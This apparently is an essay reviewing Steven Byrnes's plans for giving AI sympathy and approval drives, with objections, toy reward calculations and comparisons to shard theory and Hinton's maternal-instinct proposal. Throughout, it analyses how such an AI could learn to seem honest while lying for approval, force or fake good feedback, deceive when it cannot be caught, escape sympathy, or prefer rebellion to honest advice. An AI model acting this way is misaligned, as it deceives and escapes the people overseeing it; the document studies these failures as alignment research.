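One of the three ingredients Byrnes lists is a set of concepts of human emotions that the reward function can find, which is the symbol grounding problem again. Programmers could give the machine its own emotions and let it understand other people's through them, as he thinks brains do. They could write the concepts by hand, but he doubts this would work, because the hard part is specifying how "ashamed" relates to everything else in the world. Or they could have the machine watch many videos of people and then search its network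 for the patterns that represent emotions, which is the method he leans towards. Any of these methods would be easier with a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.

The machine must also use these concepts when it meets people, so Byrnes would make attention to people somewhat rewarding in itself. The reward could be triggered by face and speech detectors, which engineers already know how to build. They would have to set its strength carefully, because in the simulation by Triesch and colleagues, a simulated infant that found its caregiver's face too rewarding learned little about anything else.

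Finally, thoughts about people's feelings must produce reward. Videos could teach a machine sympathy, but nobody in a video is thinking about the machine, so approval would need live conversation. A person might give it a problem and say "great!" when it finds the answer. Programmers could use a video classifier to decide whose approval counts. Byrnes points out that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire. But anyone who could alter or fool the classifier would also control whom the machine tries to please.

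### Two routes to pride

Choosing whose approval counts does not determine what the machine will take pride in. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, people Bob admires think highly of wine experts, so he becomes one. On the "desire-first" route, Bob simply loves wine, so he comes to like people who talk about it well, starts to admire them, and feels proud when he imagines how they would see him.

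A child who learns honesty to please a parent is on the person-first route, which Byrnes distrusts for machines. Suppose Hugh has approved 100 of a machine's answers. Only 80 were honest, but all 100 made a good impression on him. A machine that learns from what its rewarded answers had in common will learn to make a good impression. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the answer seems. Byrnes expects such a machine to lie and cheat for approval, a more dangerous version of what chatbots do when they drop correct answers because a user objects. Developers could try to lock in its motives after it had learned honesty and before it discovered deception, but he doubts that honesty would come first.

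He prefers to start from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. A machine with these desires would come to admire people who explain things clearly, imagine their approval, and take pride in its own clarity and honesty. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it found, including what they did not want to hear. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.

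The main evidence for the desire-first route is Byrnes's account of his own temperament, which he says also makes the idea appealing to him. *Social drives 2* gives a less flattering example, in which an eight-year-old begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult says twice that he doesn't care but watches anyway, and the boy thanks him, beaming. The boy loves the game and assumes the adult enjoys it too. A robot with the same disposition might lecture the grandmother about bacteria for an hour and assume she is interested because she stays silent.

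Enjoying finding things out does not guarantee honesty, either. A card counter may enjoy working out the odds and still hide them from the casino. Byrnes would therefore keep some desire for real people's approval, because it brings respect for others' wishes, even though it also brings a temptation to flatter them. He does not know what the balance should be.

### Caring about the wrong beings

A machine with Sympathy Reward could care about too few beings, and be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or about too many, and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks that in humans, built-in detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, while culture and experience determine whether people care about less clear cases, such as flies.

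Sympathy can also give a learner a reason to get this wrong. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, one remedy is to help the friend and another is to stop thinking about them. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which people escape sympathy:

- They look away.
- They stop seeing the sufferer as a person.
- They come to see the sufferer as an enemy.
- They decide that the sufferer is unimportant.
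- They persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine.

A robot could do the same. If the grandmother's arthritis lowered its reward and it could not cure her, it would get more reward by staying in the garage, away from her.

Byrnes replies that pride works against this in people, because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, and that anxiety can keep their attention on a problem they would rather ignore. Engineers could also do better than evolution by training detectors specifically on people. Fixing the machine's setting at "friend" would stop it from treating a sufferer as an enemy, but would not prevent the other four escapes.

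He would aim the detectors at people and not at animals, reasoning that most people want animals treated well, at least when it requires no sacrifice. This would leave animals with little protection where treating them well is expensive, as it is on many farms. Another reader of his notes suggested that a machine's concern might fade with distance, so that it looked after its own country devotedly but cared very little about any other.

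### Being good when nobody can catch you

Byrnes debates whether wanting approval makes people good or only careful. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He can picture this only because there is some chance of being caught. A machine far cleverer than everyone around it could make plans that it couldn't imagine anyone discovering, so shame would not hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it might also alter people's brains to make them admire it more.

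In his reply, he first examines the same feeling more closely. He worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, but annoying people in public hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he fears failing by his own standard. Some people also live by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed into approving.

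But people cut off from others, or given unchecked power over them, often behave worse, so pride may depend on occasional contact with people who can object. Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as someone who held great power and stayed fairly humble. The example is debatable because Lee's government detained opponents without trial. Byrnes ultimately thinks pride can survive great differences in power, but only if the motives form in the right way.

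A comment on *6 reasons* describes a way Approval Reward can fail. The commenter had been extremely selfless, and deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional one they chose. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is one person's unverified account, but the same change might be much easier for a machine that could edit its own code. Byrnes told another commenter that he has "strong concerns" about whether Approval Reward would work in such a machine.

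### Outcomes against virtues

Sympathy gives the machine an outcome to bring about, while pride mostly affects how it acts. Byrnes considers the worry that pursuit of the outcome would eventually override pride. A machine that wanted both universal bliss and to follow social norms might shift the norms a little each year, until people approved of bliss machines. Byrnes answers that a proud machine with foresight would notice where this was leading and object. He adds that a very strong Sympathy Reward produces forced bliss and a very weak one does nothing, so some strength in between should do good without overriding everything else.

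That last argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose ordinary help gives the grandmother 1 unit of pleasure and takes effort worth 0.5 to the robot, while forced bliss gives her 100 units at a cost of 100 in imagined disapproval. If w is the strength of Sympathy Reward, the robot's options are worth:

- doing nothing: 0
- ordinary help: w − 0.5
- forced bliss: 100w − 100

The robot does nothing if w is below 0.5, helps her if w is between 0.5 and about 1, and forces bliss on her if w is higher. If the robot becomes more capable and can produce 1,000 units of pleasure for the same disapproval, forced bliss is worth 1,000w − 100, which beats doing nothing once w passes 0.1. Ordinary help isn't worth the effort until w reaches 0.5, so no value of w makes the robot choose it.

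Diminishing returns would reopen the gap. If the robot valued x units of her pleasure at w × ln(1 + x), then 1,000 units would be worth only about ten times as much as 1 unit, and the robot would give ordinary help for any w between about 0.7 and 16. Similarly, Byrnes suggests in *6 reasons* that a machine with two goals and diminishing returns on each would keep dividing its effort between them. Diminishing returns protect a single grandmother better than they protect everybody, because a machine that adds up pleasure over billions of people can still gain enormously from a plan that forces bliss on them all.

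*Foom and Doom 2* describes another argument for pessimism, that a machine with mixed motives will reflect on them and end up with purely outcome-based goals. The proposal depends on this being wrong. Most people have mixed motives all their lives, which is some evidence against the argument, but they have far less power to rewrite themselves than such a machine would.

### The updating dilemma

Even if programmers found the right balance, they would still have to decide how long to keep training the machine's sense of good and bad. Suppose people label a robot's remarks as honest or dishonest, and the labels shape its immediate reaction to each thing it considers saying. If this training never stops, the robot learns to prefer whatever people label as honest, including falsehoods that nobody can detect. It will find more of these as it learns and invents more. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting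 AGI desires* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the machine's motives fit its reward so closely that it forces people to give it good feedback.

If the labelling stops after a year, the robot keeps the reactions it had then, including a dislike of making false statements. Later it realizes that it can mislead the grandmother without saying anything false, by choosing which news she sees. Nobody labelled that kind of deception, so the robot may not dislike it. In the same way, a gosling could lose track of its mother if the circuit that recognizes her stopped learning.

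Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about values. If designers don't lock in the belief that torture is wrong, nobody can predict whether the machine will still hold it after its understanding changes radically. Locking it in prevents moral growth and may make the machine brittle when the world changes.

For a long time he rejected every plan because it failed on one side or the other. He now thinks people would face both dilemmas even without AI, and if he has to choose, he would mostly let the updating and the change continue, as humans do. He hopes that his truth-seeking machine would warn people about a new technology before anyone built it, which would postpone some of the trouble. But he concedes that thinking hard about philosophy could change a machine's concepts as much as a new technology could. One reader suggested a machine that predicts where its own changes will lead, so that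 it could refuse a step that would end in torture. It would have to judge the outcome by its current values, so those would need to be fairly good already.

### When the learner outgrows the caregiver

Childhood provides little evidence about a learner that becomes far more capable than the people who raised it. Young children cannot overpower their parents and can seldom fool them. When they grow up, other adults are about as capable as they are and can still object. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes argues that institutions work because something like 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, so they can contain the rest. They could not contain a single machine that was stronger than everyone else in this way.

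Byrnes's own account of approval gives reasons to worry. He says people care most about the approval of those they find important, and that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds but ignore those of 40-year-olds. A machine that had surpassed its caregivers might stop finding them important. A commenter also asked what would happen if copies of an AI came to want one another's approval instead of ours. Powerful people also tend to surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes attributes this partly to Approval Reward, because flattery is pleasant and powerful people can choose their company. A powerful machine could do the same, or turn honest people into flatterers.

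Programmers could try to prevent this by fixing whose approval counts. Byrnes thinks a machine built to his plans would choose to keep the motives its programmers gave it, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully. This view is in tension with his argument that Approval Reward gives people little reason to preserve their values, and leaves them content to change as long as the people they admire approve.

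An imagined caregiver's judgment is also limited. If a machine is designing a technology that Hugh has never heard of, the Hugh it imagines has no opinion about the details. A commenter suggested rewarding the machine for explaining its plans until the imagined Hugh could understand them. That would help with plans that have a simple explanation, but not much with false explanations that sound convincing. Byrnes notes that experts already accept many incorrect plans for making AI safe.

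In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ants. In one story, they kill an anteater that threatens the colonies and feel deeply satisfied. When the ants later begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason, the people are unsure whether they should respond. They keep doing their tasks well and are not especially troubled. They have never harmed or deceived an ant. A machine could be just as diligent towards people and still fail them if it cared more about its tasks than about how people were doing.

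### Other ways to give a machine its values

Some researchers think a special social drive is unnecessary. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards shaped partly by people's feedback. For example, a fitness agent might earn reward when its user's resting heart rate fell, and the user could complain if the agent became a nuisance. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make it care about people. An agent that earns reward from good feedback can earn more by deceiving or threatening the person who gives the feedback.

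Defenders can reply that a young agent would be too weak to threaten anybody, and would have formed decent values before it grew strong. Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, suggests how this might happen. On this view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the rewarded act, in the kind of situation where they occurred, rather than becoming the learner's goal. A person ends up with many separate values as a result. A child praised for sharing would come to value sharing with friends, and need not care about praise itself. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rejects the related assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximize reward. Its author regrets spending thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking because of that assumption.

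Byrnes includes shard theory among explanations he finds "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying". He thinks a learner soon unlearns any desire that stops predicting reward. As he would expect, the learner without an ISR model gave up walking to its square after the caregiver left. People who stay honest for decades after their parents stop praising them fit shard theory, but also his own account, in which imagined approval keeps rewarding them. Researchers could test the two views by secretly rewarding an agent for following rules and then measuring what it does when it has good reason to think nobody is watching.

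*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether a safe AI's motives need to resemble human ones. It grants that people would find it harder to predict how an AI with strange motives would act in a new situation. But current AI systems behave acceptably in many situations their developers never trained them on. If strange drives produce that behaviour, strangeness alone may not make an AI unsafe.

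A reader of Byrnes's notes proposed making AI averse to risk, so that it would prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied with an example in which a rebellion would succeed half the time, while people would follow the AI's honest advice on preventing a catastrophe only 40% of the time. If either attempt fails, the catastrophe destroys the AI too. Rebellion has both the better odds and the larger payoff, so even a very cautious AI would prefer it to honest advice. The reader answered that people could let the AI act without persuading them first. Byrnes said an AI with that much freedom could take what it wanted at no risk.

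### Machines as mothers

Fortune (2025) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, instead wants AI to be the caregiver. At a conference in August 2025, he said that AI should have maternal instincts and treat people as its babies. He expects any intelligent agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he thinks people will not be able to keep a superior machine submissive. He says a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he told the audience. According to Entrepreneur, he also said he did not know how to build such an instinct.

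Hinton has kept returning to the idea. A critical article in TechCentral.ie (2026) mentions a Canadian radio interview from February 2026 and quotes his reason for preferring AI mothers to AI assistants: "you can't fire your mother". BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* notes that he has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

The proposal has one advantage over a child's drives. Human parents are far more powerful than their babies and mostly look after them even when nobody is watching, which is direct evidence that concern for others can survive a great difference in power. Hinton also argues, in remarks quoted by Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, that most AI mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. The argument is limited but sound, because an agent that cares about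 something has a reason to keep caring about it.

Maternal instincts carry many of the same risks as sympathy. A machine would have to recognize people as its babies, and a mother's devotion to her own child can make her indifferent to other people's children. Byrnes sees no separate use for love in his plans because he thinks engineering it would be much the same as engineering the sympathy and approval rewards.

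Babies also have only limited control over their mothers. A baby's crying gets its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats and when it sleeps. Hinton illustrates the danger of superintelligence by describing an adult managing a three-year-old with sweets. His AI mother would have the same power over people but kinder reasons for using it. Human mothers give up that power as their children grow up, but people might never catch up with an AI that kept improving.
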